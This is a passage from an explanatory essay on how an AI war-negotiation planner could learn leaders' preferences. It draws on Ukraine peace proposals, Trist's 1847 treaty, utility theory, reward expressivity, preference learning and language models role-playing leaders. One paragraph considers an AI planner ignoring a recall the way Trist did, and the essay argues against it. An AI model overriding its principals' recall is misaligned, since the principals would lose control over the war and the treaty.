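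### The American plans for Ukraine

In late 2025 the Trump administration proposed a peace plan for Ukraine. As CSIS describes it, the plan would have required Ukraine to recognise Crimea and the Donbas as Russian, accept a frozen front line in Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, cap its army, hold elections within 100 days and agree to a full amnesty, in return for a security guarantee that rested mainly on economic sanctions.

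CSIS thought that Russia would probably agree to the initial terms, but that Ukraine's government was unlikely to survive the territorial concessions. In Putnam's framework, the plan was outside Ukraine's win-set, whatever President Zelensky himself might have accepted. A planner that searched the plan for a security guarantee would have found one, but only in wording, since it committed nobody to fight.

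The proposals changed in 2026. In October, the Washington Post reported a package covering reconstruction, security guarantees, a ceasefire along the front line and energy agreements, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. and Europe draft new four-point Ukraine peace plan* (2026). In The Economist's outline, which appears in Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026), Ukraine would give up its bid to join NATO in exchange for investment and European Union membership, and Russia would get sanctions relief. YAC News' *U.S. sought Donbas withdrawal for NATO seat, Zelenskyy says* (2026) reported that American negotiators asked in November whether Ukraine would leave the rest of the Donbas in return for NATO membership.

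Both governments have published enough to write a rough rule for each. A source close to Zelensky's office told Meduza that Ukraine was ready for a ceasefire on the line of contact "as soon as today" but would not give up its territories. At the end of November, Zelensky was still willing to stop at the present front line without recognising Russia's annexations, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (2026). At the November talks in Abu Dhabi, Russia still demanded the part of the Donetsk region that it hasn't captured (Zoria, *Day one in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). Putin also wants a final settlement instead of a pause in the fighting, and Russia opposes European forces in Ukraine.

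| Provision | Ukraine's public position | Russia's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise Crimea and the Donbas as Russian (2025) | Outside | Inside |
| Ceasefire on the present front line (October 2026) | Inside, without recognition | Outside |
| Demilitarised zone in the Donbas (October 2026) | Depends on who withdraws and who governs | Depends on who governs |
| Ukraine leaves the rest of the Donbas and joins NATO (November 2026) | Outside | Probably outside, because of NATO |
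| European forces as a security guarantee | Inside | Outside |

No provision is clearly inside both sets. The main conflict is that Russia demands land that Ukraine refuses to leave. The demilitarised zone remains a possible point of agreement mainly because the published outline leaves open who would govern it. Both sides might be able to sign that wording and then disagree about whose police patrol the towns.

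The offer of NATO membership in exchange for the Donbas was also an unforeseen term. "It was the first time this had been raised," Zelensky said, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine Donbas ask signals potential shift in Washington's negotiation tactics* (2026). The Americans were in effect asking whether Ukraine's rule had an "or" in it, so that Ukraine would accept either the land or a strong enough guarantee. Ukraine had already refused a similar trade for guarantees short of membership, according to YAC News' *Ukraine rejected U.S. demand to surrender Donbas for NATO-like guarantees* (2026). That refusal might mean that no guarantee could replace the land. It might also mean that Ukraine doubted the guarantee, and the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had reportedly called even NATO membership unrealistic in private.

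Russia has also added issues. YAC News' *Russia demands talks on crippling NATO before Ukraine ceasefire* (2026) reported that Russia wanted to discuss pulling NATO back to its 1997 positions before any ceasefire. Ukraine couldn't grant this because the decision belongs to NATO's members. A planner would need to recognise such a term and pass it to governments that could answer it.

Ukraine has particular reasons to include enforcement in its description of acceptable settlements. CSIS notes that Russia broke the first Minsk agreement of 2014, and that the second slowed the fighting but helped create the conditions for the 2022 invasion. A rule that specified only a ceasefire line might have accepted another agreement like Minsk. Withdrawing from the rest of Donetsk could also be the kind of concession that Powell warns about, because Ukraine would give up defended ground and have to meet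 any new attack from positions further back.

Military operations can change what the other side says it will accept. On 19 November, Putin said that Russia's Security Council had discussed a partial ceasefire but that Russia wouldn't negotiate one after strikes on the Crimean Bridge, according to Meduza's *No territorial concessions, retaliation for Crimean Bridge strikes* (2026). He may never have intended to agree to one, but a planner that recommended the strikes should have counted the possible loss of a ceasefire as a drawback.

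The table tests public positions, which may be far from the real ones. Meduza's *Witkoff and Kushner brief the Senate on Russia–Ukraine peace talks* (2026) reported that the American envoy Jared Kushner, after briefing senators on 1 December, said leaders' public statements were "very different from the conversations we have privately". Kushner has an interest in sounding hopeful, and Senator Chris Coons left the same briefing without a much clearer idea of what was under discussion. But by Putnam's argument, both governments have a reason to make their win-sets look small. Vivdych (2026) reported the next day, in *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow*, that the United States and its European partners were preparing "concepts" to share with Moscow.

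A planner working for Ukraine should treat Russia's public demands as one of several possibilities for the least Russia would accept, and keep testing them with offers. If it took those demands as Russia's true minimum, it would find no zone of agreement and prepare for a long war. It shouldn't have to guess which settlements Ukraine would accept, because it can ask the government in Kyiv.

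## Ranking possible outcomes

Northland's president may not know how much territory a security guarantee is worth, but still know that 60% of the province with a guarantee is better than 60% without one. A ranked list of outcomes requires only judgments of this kind, without estimates of how much better one outcome is than another.

Ministers can sometimes agree on how to rank outcomes even when they disagree on how to score them. The three ministers who valued the guarantee at 5, 15 and 40 points would all rank 70% of the province without a guarantee above 25% with one. Even the minister who values the guarantee most scores the first package at 70 and the second at 65. Governments often rank outcomes already in their instructions to diplomats, which name a first choice and then fallbacks, as Japan's did for the naval talks of 1921.

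### Nicholas Trist's instructions

In April 1847, eleven months into the war with Mexico, President James Polk's cabinet wrote instructions for Nicholas Trist, the chief clerk of the State Department, to join the American army in Mexico and sign a treaty if the Mexican government was willing. Hunter Miller's documentary edition of the *Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo* prints the instructions in full. They came from Secretary of State James Buchanan and listed packages of territory and rights, with the most Trist could pay for each.

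| What Mexico would grant | Maximum payment |
|---|---|
| New Mexico, Upper California, Lower California and transit across the Isthmus of Tehuantepec | $30 million |
| New Mexico, Upper California and Lower California | $25 million |
| New Mexico, Upper California and transit | $25 million |
| New Mexico and Upper California | $20 million |

The draft treaty that Trist carried offered $15 million for everything in the top row. He was to pay less if he could, and more only if he had good reason to think that Mexico would otherwise break off the talks. There could be no treaty without the bottom row. The ministers had disagreed about the money. According to *Scott at Puebla*, a chapter of Rives's history of the two countries, Buchanan wanted to stop at $15 million, while Polk would pay $30 million rather than go without a treaty.

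Because this list includes prices, it shows how much the cabinet valued the terms as well as how it ranked them. The cabinet would pay $5 million more for Lower California and another $5 million for the transit rights. Buchanan also told Trist that acquiring Lower California was "of the greatest importance", but Trist could not have worked out a price from that phrase alone.

The prices were less useful for persuading Mexico. When the two sides met under an armistice outside Mexico City, Trist let the Mexican president, Santa Anna, know through an intermediary that he could pay the highest sum in his instructions. This had little effect, because the Mexican negotiators cared more about how much land they gave up. Trist also mentioned that he didn't have to insist on Lower California, and they immediately took this fallback as their starting point, treating it as settled that Mexico would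 keep the territory.

Trist then went beyond his list. In early September he suggested that Mexico propose a neutral zone between the Nueces River and the Rio Grande, land the United States regarded as part of Texas, and a Pacific border that would leave San Diego in Mexico. He offered to refer the proposal to Washington and ask for the armistice to continue for the forty to forty-five days a reply would take. Santa Anna rejected the idea, the talks collapsed, and the Americans occupied Mexico City on 14 September. Polk was angry that Trist had made the suggestion at all. Even offering to refer the proposal weakened the American bargaining position, because it showed Mexico that American demands might be flexible. Buchanan also complained that the pause would have given a beaten army time to recover.

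By then Polk's aims were growing. In July, Buchanan had told Trist to seek a border along the 32nd parallel, which would take in the whole Gila valley and a promising railway route. Trist was not to delay a treaty for it. On 6 October Buchanan recalled him without giving him a new list. Mexico would now have to ask for peace, and the terms would depend on later events and on the lives the United States had lost and the money it had spent in the meantime. In the bargaining model past losses don't affect the reservation point, but Polk's government intended to demand more because of them.

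The recall reached Trist on 16 November. He told the Mexican government that he was leaving, then decided on 4 December to stay and make a treaty anyway. He admitted that his terms would not satisfy the US government's current views. But he believed that it still wanted peace, that Mexico could concede no more, and that the opportunity might never return.

Mexico's instructions to its negotiators, dated 30 December, were also a ranked list. The negotiators were to propose first that a congress of American republics decide the dispute, then arbitration by a friendly country, and only then a new border. They were to accept no less than $30 million for the border. Trist's ceiling for New Mexico and Upper California was $20 million, so the two sides' instructions left no zone of agreement. He offered $15 million and refused to raise the offer, and the Mexican government gave way. Its declared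 minimum of $30 million was well above what it would really accept.

The treaty of 2 February 1848 gave the United States New Mexico, Upper California and the Rio Grande border for $15 million, but not Lower California or the transit rights. These terms matched the bottom row of the April list, and the price was $5 million below the maximum for that row. Polk wrote in his diary that if he were making the treaty now, he would demand more territory, perhaps up to the Sierra Madre. He still sent it to the Senate, which approved it with amendments by 38 votes to 14.

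Trist's success is a poor argument for letting an AI planner ignore a recall. He guessed correctly what Polk would accept, but Polk could have disowned the treaty, and Trist had not been directing the war in the meantime. A planner that also directed the fighting could leave its principal with much less choice.

### What the order leaves out

Polk clearly preferred a larger gain to Trist's treaty, and Trist's treaty to losing New Mexico and California. But he couldn't decide whether to sign from that ranking alone, because he had to compare a treaty he could have for certain with a gamble on something better or much worse. According to his diary, he doubted that Mexico would ever consent to more, and he feared that a hostile House of Representatives would refuse him men and money, that the army would waste away, and that he might have to withdraw and lose both provinces.

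Suppose Northland's cabinet ranks full control of the province above partition, and partition above losing the province. Southland offers partition. If Northland fights on, it has a 60% chance of full control and a 40% chance of losing the province. Leaving aside the lives and money lost in fighting, whether Northland should accept depends on how much the cabinet values partition relative to the other two outcomes.

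| Full control | Partition | Loss | Value of fighting on | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 0 | 60 | Accept partition |
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 | Fight on |

The ranking is the same in both rows. Subtracting 10 points for the costs of war would lower the value of fighting on to 50 but would not change either decision.

A ranking of outcomes is enough for some choices. A plan with a 60% chance of full control, 30% of partition and 10% of loss is better than a second plan with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, whatever partition is worth. Other choices depend on the value of partition. A cautious plan might have a 40% chance of full control, a 60% chance of partition and no chance of loss. If full control is worth 100 points, partition 70 and loss 0, the cautious plan is slightly better than the first, at 82 points to 81. If partition is worth 40, the cautious plan is clearly worse, at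 64 to 72. A planner with only the ranking could reject the second plan, but would have no basis for choosing between the first and the cautious one.

Software that requires numerical scores may assign them by spacing the outcomes evenly. With three outcomes, partition would score 50, and the planner would fight on. If a minister added a fourth outcome between partition and loss, such as a partition that leaves the prisoners behind, ordinary partition would rise to 67 and the planner would accept it, although Northland's ranking of the original three had not changed.

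### Asking leaders about gambles

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to use choices between gambles to measure the strength of preferences, which a ranking leaves out. Suppose an analyst scores full control at 100 and loss at 0, then asks the president to choose between certain partition and a gamble that ends in either full control or loss. The analyst adjusts the chance of full control until the president doesn't care which to take. If that happens at 70%, partition is worth 70.

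The method works if the president's choices meet four conditions. The president must be able to compare any two gambles, and must not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For each outcome in the middle, there must be a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the president considers equally good. And mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, must not reverse the president's choice between them. Someone who meets these conditions chooses as if assigning each outcome a value and maximising the average value, weighted by probability. These values are unique once the values of the best and worst outcomes are fixed.

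People often break the last condition. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Eighty percent took the certain sum. But when both chances were cut to a quarter, making the choice one between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the larger prize. Taking the certain sum implies that 3,000 is worth more than 80% of the value of 4,000, while choosing the larger prize in the second case implies that it is worth less. A planner that offered the president choices with a guaranteed outcome might therefore get different values from one that offered only risky choices.

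The president may dispute the odds ("we'd never lose the whole province") instead of answering the question. A written record that the president would gamble the province at 70% odds would also be politically dangerous. With only three outcomes, the question is hardly easier than the decision itself, because the president must still decide how good the odds would have to be to refuse partition. The method saves more effort on a longer list. With twenty outcomes, eighteen such answers would let the planner compare any plans that lead to them.

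The answers don't have to be exact. If the president puts the break-even chance between 50% and 70%, the planner can recommend accepting partition when the chance of victory is 40% and refusing it at 80%. At 60%, it should refer the decision to the president. A president who hates gambling will demand a high chance of victory before giving up partition, so the value of 70 already includes that dislike, and the planner must not adjust for risk again.

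### Where acceptability ends

A ranked list has no bottom line until the cabinet marks one. The simplest way is to rank fighting on among the settlements:

1. 60% of the province with a guarantee
2. 60% without a guarantee
3. 40% with a guarantee
4. Fighting on
5. 40% without a guarantee

The planner may accept anything above the fourth line, which is fighting on. If Southland offers 50% without a guarantee, the offer belongs between the second and fifth items, because more land is better. It could still rank above or below fighting on, so the planner would have to refer it to the cabinet. The cabinet may also be unable to rank some outcomes at all.

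The mark can move while the settlements stay in the same order. If Northland's chance of winning rises from 60% to 70%, fighting on might or might not overtake the third item. The list doesn't show how large the gap between them was, so the planner can't calculate the mark's new position. It can only ask the ministers to rank fighting on again whenever the forecast changes substantially. Polk's cabinet never did this for Trist. It considered cutting the maximum payments after the battle of Cerro Gordo in April but didn't, and then recalled him in October because the war had changed.

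### Rankings too long to write out

Northland's three issues allow 404 packages, too many for a cabinet to rank by hand. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, builds a ranking from statements about one issue at a time. Each statement holds all else being equal, and it may depend on another issue. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012) defines the network as a diagram of which preferences depend on which issues, with a table of preferences for each issue.

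Suppose the cabinet makes three statements:

- 60% of the province is better than 40%.
- Having the prisoners back is better than leaving them.
- With 60%, foreign troops are better than a demilitarised zone, because the border would be long and exposed. With 40%, the border follows a river and the zone is better.

These cover eight packages, which form 28 pairs. To compare two packages, the planner looks for a chain of improvements that each change one term. One chain goes from 40% with foreign troops to 40% with a zone, then to 60% with a zone, then to 60% with foreign troops, so the last package is better than the first. Chains like this rank 22 of the pairs.

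The other six all require a choice between the prisoners' return and more land or better security. One compares 60% without the prisoners to 40% with them, a choice Southland is likely to force on Northland. No chain connects these two packages, because the cabinet never said what it would give up for the prisoners. *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (2013) concedes that such statements "could be considered somewhat weak", but adds that a network's structure can yield surprisingly strong conclusions.

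Searching for chains can also be slow. For some networks the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve large cases efficiently. Finding the best package is a separate and often easier task, and *CP-nets* (2011) gives an algorithm for it. But Southland is unlikely to offer the settlement Northland likes best, so the planner will mostly need to compare packages.

A strict priority order lets the planner compare any two packages. The cabinet ranks the issues by importance, and the planner considers each lower issue only to break ties on those above it. The short instruction "prisoners, then guarantee, then land" ranks all 404 packages.

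The flaw in ranking issues by strict priority is that the smallest difference on the top issue outweighs everything below it. Southland holds 400 prisoners. If the planner counts how many come home, it will prefer getting back 381 prisoners and none of the province to getting back 380 prisoners and all of it. Risk makes this worse, because the planner would also give up the whole province to raise the chance of a full return of prisoners from 98% to 98.1%.

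The cabinet might tell the planner to ignore differences of fewer than ten prisoners. This can make the ranking circular, even though the rule seems sensible.

| Package | Prisoners returned | Share of province |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 40 |
| B | 392 | 50 |
| C | 384 | 60 |

The planner ranks B above A because a difference of eight prisoners doesn't count and B has more land. It ranks C above B for the same reason. But it ranks A above C, because they differ by sixteen prisoners, which does count. Southland could therefore lead the planner from A to B to C through steps that each rank as improvements, and leave it with a package it ranks below A. A fixed cutoff avoids this. If any return of at least 380 prisoners counts as complete, all three packages tie on prisoners and C ranks first because it has the most land.

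### Preferences that a reward can't express

Even a complete and consistent ranking may be impossible to train into a planner in the usual way. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Its policy is its rule for what to do in each situation, or state. The standard kind of reward, called Markov, depends only on the current state and action, so earlier events affect it only if the state records them.

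In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether Markov rewards can express three types of preference, namely a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories (the sequences of states and actions that the system passes through). They proved that Markov rewards can express many preferences of each type, but not all.

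Suppose Northland's planner decides on Monday whether to give up the northern valley, and on Tuesday whether to give up the southern one. The cabinet would accept giving up exactly one valley, and doesn't mind which. Tuesday's reward doesn't depend on Monday's choice.

Holding the north and giving up the south must earn more than holding both, so giving up the south must earn more than holding it. But giving up the north and holding the south must earn more than giving up both, so holding the south must earn more than giving it up. These two requirements contradict each other. The weights for the gas field and its pipeline failed for the same reason, but they applied to the terms of a treaty rather than a course of action.

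*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes this counterexample in abstract form, with two states in which the only acceptable policies choose different actions. It also describes another, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. Both policies always collect the same reward, so no reward function can rank one above the other. This matters for contingency plans because if Northland's planner never loses the capital in training, it can't learn from its rewards to prefer a ceasefire to a last stand when the capital falls.

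A later paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), proves that a Markov reward can make a set of policies exactly the best ones only if the set is defined by listing the permitted actions for each state separately and allowing every combination of them. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test because the permitted direction in one state depends on the choice in another. A Markov reward also can't make random play the only best policy. If a planner should keep Southland guessing about which of three crossings it will attack, it could learn from such a reward that all three are equally good, but not that it has to choose among them at random.

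Keeping several scores separate solves part of the problem. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that rewards with more than one dimension can pick out every set of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, apart from degenerate cases. In the valleys example, one score could count the valleys Northland holds and another the valleys it gives up, with a minimum of one for each. This is similar to the earlier rules that set a minimum for each issue in a settlement.

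Another solution is to let the reward depend on what has happened so far. A reward machine does this, so Tuesday's reward could depend on Monday's choice. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering with the same structure as the valleys, which reward machines can produce but Markov rewards can't. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this will eventually happen", can also express that ordering. However, when both the policy and its surroundings are deterministic, a formula in this language is either satisfied or not, so it can't rank three policies. A formula could specify which settlements Northland's planner should accept, but not also that 70% of the province is better than 60%.

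A cabinet can still state instructions that, by these theorems, a Markov reward cannot teach. "Give up exactly one valley" is easy to write down, and a few lines of code could check a plan against it. Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable Markov reward for training or establish that none exists. The algorithms need a full model of the environment, which is realistic for two valleys but not for a whole war, so a war planner's designers would probably have to test them on simplified versions of the cabinet's instructions.

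## Learning leaders' preferences from their words and choices

If a president won't write down a minimum score or rank a list of outcomes, a planner can still build learned preferences, a model that predicts which settlements the president would accept, from the president's answers to questions, rejections of offers and speeches. The planner could fit the model to the president's answers to paired comparisons or to past decisions. It could also have a language model play the president and record its answers.

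### Choosing between two packages at a time

The usual formula for comparisons comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each option has a hidden value v, and the chance that someone picks A over B depends only on the gap between the two values:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B))

A gap of zero gives an even chance, a gap of 1.1 gives 75% and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. AI companies have used the same formula to train chatbots on people's judgments of which of two replies is better.

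The formula treats a president's choice as a matter of chance because the same person can answer a hard question differently when tired. It uses this inconsistency to measure how close two options are in the president's preferences.

Suppose Northland's president repeatedly chooses between 40% of the province with a security guarantee and a larger share without one. The president picks the larger share 20% of the time when it is 50% of the province, half the time when it is 60%, and 80% of the time when it is 70%. The even split at 60% means the guarantee is worth 20 points of territory. Going from 60% to 70% raises the odds of choosing the larger share from 1:1 to 4:1, so ten points of land add ln 4, or about 1.39, to a package's value on a log-odds scale. The planner can use this to predict answers to questions it hasn't asked. For example, the odds should be 2:1 when the larger share is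 65%.

These values don't yet give a reservation point, because adding 5 to all of them would leave every prediction unchanged. To find one, the planner has to include fighting on among the options, as with a ranked list. If the president is equally likely to choose fighting on or a share of 50 without a guarantee, then 50 is the reservation point. On the same scale, the president would choose 55 over fighting on two times in three, and 60 four times in five. The planner therefore learns how the probability of acceptance rises with the share, and somebody has to decide how high that probability must be before the planner recommends a settlement.

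The method can't measure how strongly someone prefers an option they always choose. If the president always picks A over B, the best-fitting gap in value is infinite, whether A is slightly or vastly better. Engineers can cap the gap, but then their cap determines the answer. Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. If the president takes the land in eight answers out of ten, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

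### What Ukrainians would accept

Researchers have put similar questions to thousands of people living through a war. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose terms vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each term changes the chance that people choose a package. For *At any cost* (2024), Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon ran one with 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022. Their follow-up, *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (2026), covered 2,580 people outside the occupied areas between December 2024 and January 2025.

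Each respondent in the follow-up saw four pairs of strategies for pursuing the war and had to choose one from each pair. Half considered the next three months. The other half considered the next year, with more military deaths and a higher risk of a nuclear strike.

| What varied | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory recognised as Russian | None | Crimea | Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk |
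| Political outcome | Full autonomy | Neutrality, without the EU or NATO | Russian-controlled government |
| Civilian deaths | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Military deaths, three-month version | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Military deaths, one-year version | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Nuclear risk, three-month version | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Nuclear risk, one-year version | 5% | 10% | 45% |

When respondents could avoid a Russian-controlled government, about 77% did so, close to the 79% in 2022. When no option led to such a government, 65% chose full territorial integrity whatever the harm, down from 72%. Respondents were 12 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy if it recognised Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian, compared with 20 points in 2022.

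Deaths and nuclear risk mattered much less. Each changed a strategy's chances by under 6 points when the two strategies led to different territorial or political outcomes. When the outcomes were the same, respondents did try to reduce deaths and nuclear risk. This resembles a strict priority order in which respondents compared the outcomes of the war first and used lives to break ties.

Raising the highest military toll from 24,000 to 160,000 made no clear difference to respondents' answers. But both versions described that toll as roughly twice the losses of an earlier period, and respondents may have reacted more to "twice" than to the figure. Either way, a planner that fitted a points system to these answers would calculate some number of deaths at which giving up the Donbas becomes the better choice, even though the answers don't support any such number.

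The planner would also lack a reservation point, since respondents had to choose one strategy and couldn't reject both. A Russian survey from July 2025, described in Riddle Russia's *Russians want peace but on their own terms*, had a more suitable design because fighting on was always an option. Its 3,600 respondents chose between continuing the war and starting talks on conditions that varied at random. However, Russians may not be able to answer such questions freely. Russia.Post, which reports on tests of whole sets of ceasefire terms in both countries, lists press freedom as a requirement for a peace poll and calls it unattainable.

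### Why a survey can't stand in for the president

Even a perfect survey of voters would describe their preferences rather than their leader's. Northland's president has read secret reports on ammunition, has heard what allies promise in private and may lose office over the treaty. Voters have none of that information and don't have to sign the treaty.

Averaging people's choices can also hide differences between them. If 65% of people choose territorial integrity, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of 0.62, as it would for one person who mildly prefers it. But the same 65% could come from a country where about two-thirds of people would never give up the land and the rest would always take the less destructive strategy. Ukrainians do differ in this way. Dill and colleagues found that ethnic Russians and the people most affected by the war resisted concessions less, while those who trusted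 President Zelensky most resisted them more.

Leaders also shape the public opinion that a planner might use to guess their views. Alexseev and Dembitskyi (2025) found that the diplomatic summits of August 2025 significantly increased Ukrainian support for a negotiated settlement and for partial territorial concessions. A planner that inferred a president's bottom line from polls could therefore be measuring the effect of the president's own diplomacy. It would also struggle to predict the effect of losses. Getmansky et al. point out in *Red lines versus negotiables* that findings conflict on how war changes people's willingness to make concessions.

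An experiment at the 2025 Munich Security Conference got closer to policymakers. *Preferences for Peace between Ukraine and Russia* found that 53 attendees largely shared Ukraine's position on territory, guarantees and reconstruction, but were flexible about sanctions relief and war crimes prosecutions. It also found a possible zone of agreement on Ukraine's membership of the European Union. The findings rest on only 147 choices, and few of the people who will decide how the war ends can have been among the participants.

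Surveys are better suited to estimating what a country would ratify, as long as the questions describe the deal in enough detail. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) surveyed 1,026 Ukrainians between 21 November and 2 December 2026. Grushetskyi's *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace* reports their answers to three versions of a deal in which Ukraine gives up the rest of the Donbas in return for security guarantees.

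| Guarantees in the question | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| From the US and Europe, no details | 61% | 33% |
| Only after Ukraine withdraws; no American troops, air cover or free weapons | 75% | 19% |
| Western troops deploy first and must repel any new attack | 51% | 42% |

Between 320 and 355 people heard each version, so each figure has a margin of error of 7 points. The 24-point difference between the last two rows is much too large to be chance, but the 10-point difference between the first and last is borderline. For some of the 61%, the obstacle seems to be the guarantee rather than the land itself. A planner that had seen only the first question might conclude that the land was the obstacle for all of them.

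Vague questions can draw answers that seem to conflict with people's stated positions. *Over 60% of Ukrainians ready to vote in referendum* (Mazurenko, 2026) reports that in March 2026 KIIS tested how the wording of a referendum might affect the vote. One question offered EU membership in 2027, reliable security guarantees and "territorial compromises". According to Interfax-Ukraine, 61% said yes, as did 54% of those who categorically rejected trading the Donbas for guarantees. In Russia, wording can instead lower support. ExtremeScan cites research by the Levada Centre, a Russian pollster, in which 75% would support a decision by Putin to end the war, but only 28% if it involved territorial concessions.

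Answers also go out of date. The share of Ukrainians ready to endure the war for as long as necessary fell from about 62% in October to 55% in the latest KIIS survey, mostly because more people were undecided.

### The rejected offer of 55

Past decisions have an advantage over survey answers because the president has to live with the results. Inverse reinforcement learning infers someone's aims from their behaviour by searching for a reward that would explain what they did.

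Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out methods for inferring rewards from behaviour in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), and they recognised that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every choice is then equally good. To choose among the rewards that fit, they favoured simple ones under which the observed choice beats the alternatives by a wide margin, a sensible convention that doesn't come from the behaviour itself.

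Suppose Northland's president rejects Southland's offer of 55. The planner forecasts that Northland has a 60% chance of winning and that the rest of the war would kill 10,000 Northland soldiers. For simplicity, those deaths are the only harm from continued fighting. The table lists three explanations for the refusal and what the planner should do under each if its forecast is right.

| Explanation | President's estimate of winning | Cost of war to the president | President's minimum | If 55 is the final offer | An assault that gains 1 point and kills 3,000 |
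|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 70% | 10 | 60 | Show the president the forecast, which lowers the minimum to 50 | Reject |
| Low sensitivity to cost | 60% | 2 | 58 | Fight on | Launch |
| Bluff | 60% | 10 | 50 | Recommend accepting | Reject |

The choice of explanation matters a great deal in the case of the assault. If 10,000 deaths are as bad as losing 10 points of the province, a point is worth 1,000 lives. If they are only as bad as losing 2 points, a point is worth 5,000. A planner that mistook an optimist for someone who cared little about casualties would therefore accept five times as many deaths for the same ground. If it mistook a bluff for optimism or low concern about casualties, it would keep fighting after the president was ready to settle.

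Watching the president for longer may not show which explanation is right. Suppose the three explanations are equally likely at first and Southland raises its offer to 59. An optimist would refuse, and a president with low sensitivity to cost would accept. We can only guess how often a bluffer would refuse, but suppose it is half the time. If the president refuses, the chance of optimism rises to two-thirds and the chance of a bluff stays at one-third. The president's minimum is then 60 under optimism or 50 under a bluff, and a planner that averaged the two by probability would use about 57, which is wrong in both cases.

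Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Any behaviour is compatible with any aims, given suitable assumptions about how well or badly the person pursues them. Northland's president might want peace above all else and always choose the worst way of getting it. Choosing the simplest explanation that fits doesn't solve the problem, because "this person always acts against their own aims" and "this person simply wants to do whatever they did" are both very short, and a realistic account of someone's aims and mistakes is likely to be longer. The planner can't tell aims from mistakes without assumptions that go beyond the person's behaviour.

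Common sense rules out absurd explanations, such as a president who always picks the worst option, and people successfully guess each other's aims every day. But common sense doesn't help much with the three explanations in the table, because all of them are ordinary ways for a wartime leader to behave.

More decisions would help the planner learn a leader's preferences, but wars are rare. Min's data on wars between states contain 189 periods of talks in 180 years. A company training a chatbot could collect more decisions than that in less than a day. Northland's president has rejected one offer. The planner could add other leaders' decisions to its data, but it would have to assume that the president resembles them.

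Public statements are plentiful, but leaders make them to influence their audiences, and even private instructions can overstate the least a side would accept, as Mexico's did in 1847. A speech meant to convince Southland that Northland will never take less than 70 might also lead Northland's own planner to treat 70 as the minimum.

### Language models in the role of leaders

A language model playing a president can answer thousands of questions overnight, far more than the president would have time to answer. In October 2025, CSIS researchers had GPT-4o-mini play the national leaders involved in the war in Ukraine and compared its answers with those of experts.

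The model's assessments matched the experts' on NATO membership and on recognising Russia's occupation. Both sets of assessments also ruled out formal limits on Ukraine's defence industry and accepted using frozen Russian assets to back loans for rebuilding, but not to pay for it directly. Unlike the experts, the model classed Western commercial access to Ukraine's resources as nearly a red line, although the United States was trying to make minerals part of a deal. It also classed releasing the frozen assets as unacceptable, while the experts considered this negotiable.

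None of this shows how well GPT-4o-mini imitates Putin or Zelensky, because the model was compared with experts, and where they disagree, we can't tell which is right. Their agreement isn't a reliable guide either. Both considered NATO membership non-negotiable for the foreseeable future, yet 13 months later American negotiators reportedly asked Ukraine about giving up the Donbas in exchange for membership.

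The choice of model can also affect the answers. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds tested eight older models in *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*. Llama 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 leaned towards escalation, while Claude, GPT, Llama 70B and Mistral leaned away from it. All eight gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. That could reflect real differences between those governments, or only how people write about them in the models' training data.

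Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, went further and estimated models' preference weights from their choices. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, played a five-round dispute over American pressure to acquire Greenland. The roles were the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each round every player chose one of eight actions, such as a bilateral offer, economic pressure, an appeal to an international institution or a concession. Adl and Williams assumed that a model values an action at:

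u = α(own gain) + β(kindness × other side's gain) − γ(inequality) − δ(norm violation) − η(broken commitment)

"Kindness" is +1 if the other side has just cooperated, −1 if it has escalated, and 0 otherwise. The researchers then looked for the weights that best explained the choices, using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that handles eight options instead of two.

The estimated weight on norms was 4.64 for Claude Opus 4.7 and −1.17 for Kimi K2.6, where a negative weight would imply a preference for breaking norms. These estimates are imprecise. When Adl and Williams tested the method on artificial data with known weights, the errors were 56% to 106% of the range of the true weights, so they rely on the signs and rankings instead. The estimates also conflict with the paper's theory, which predicts that a player will tend to cooperate if 3β + 4γ is greater than α. Kimi met that condition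 by the widest margin of the eight models but escalated the most.

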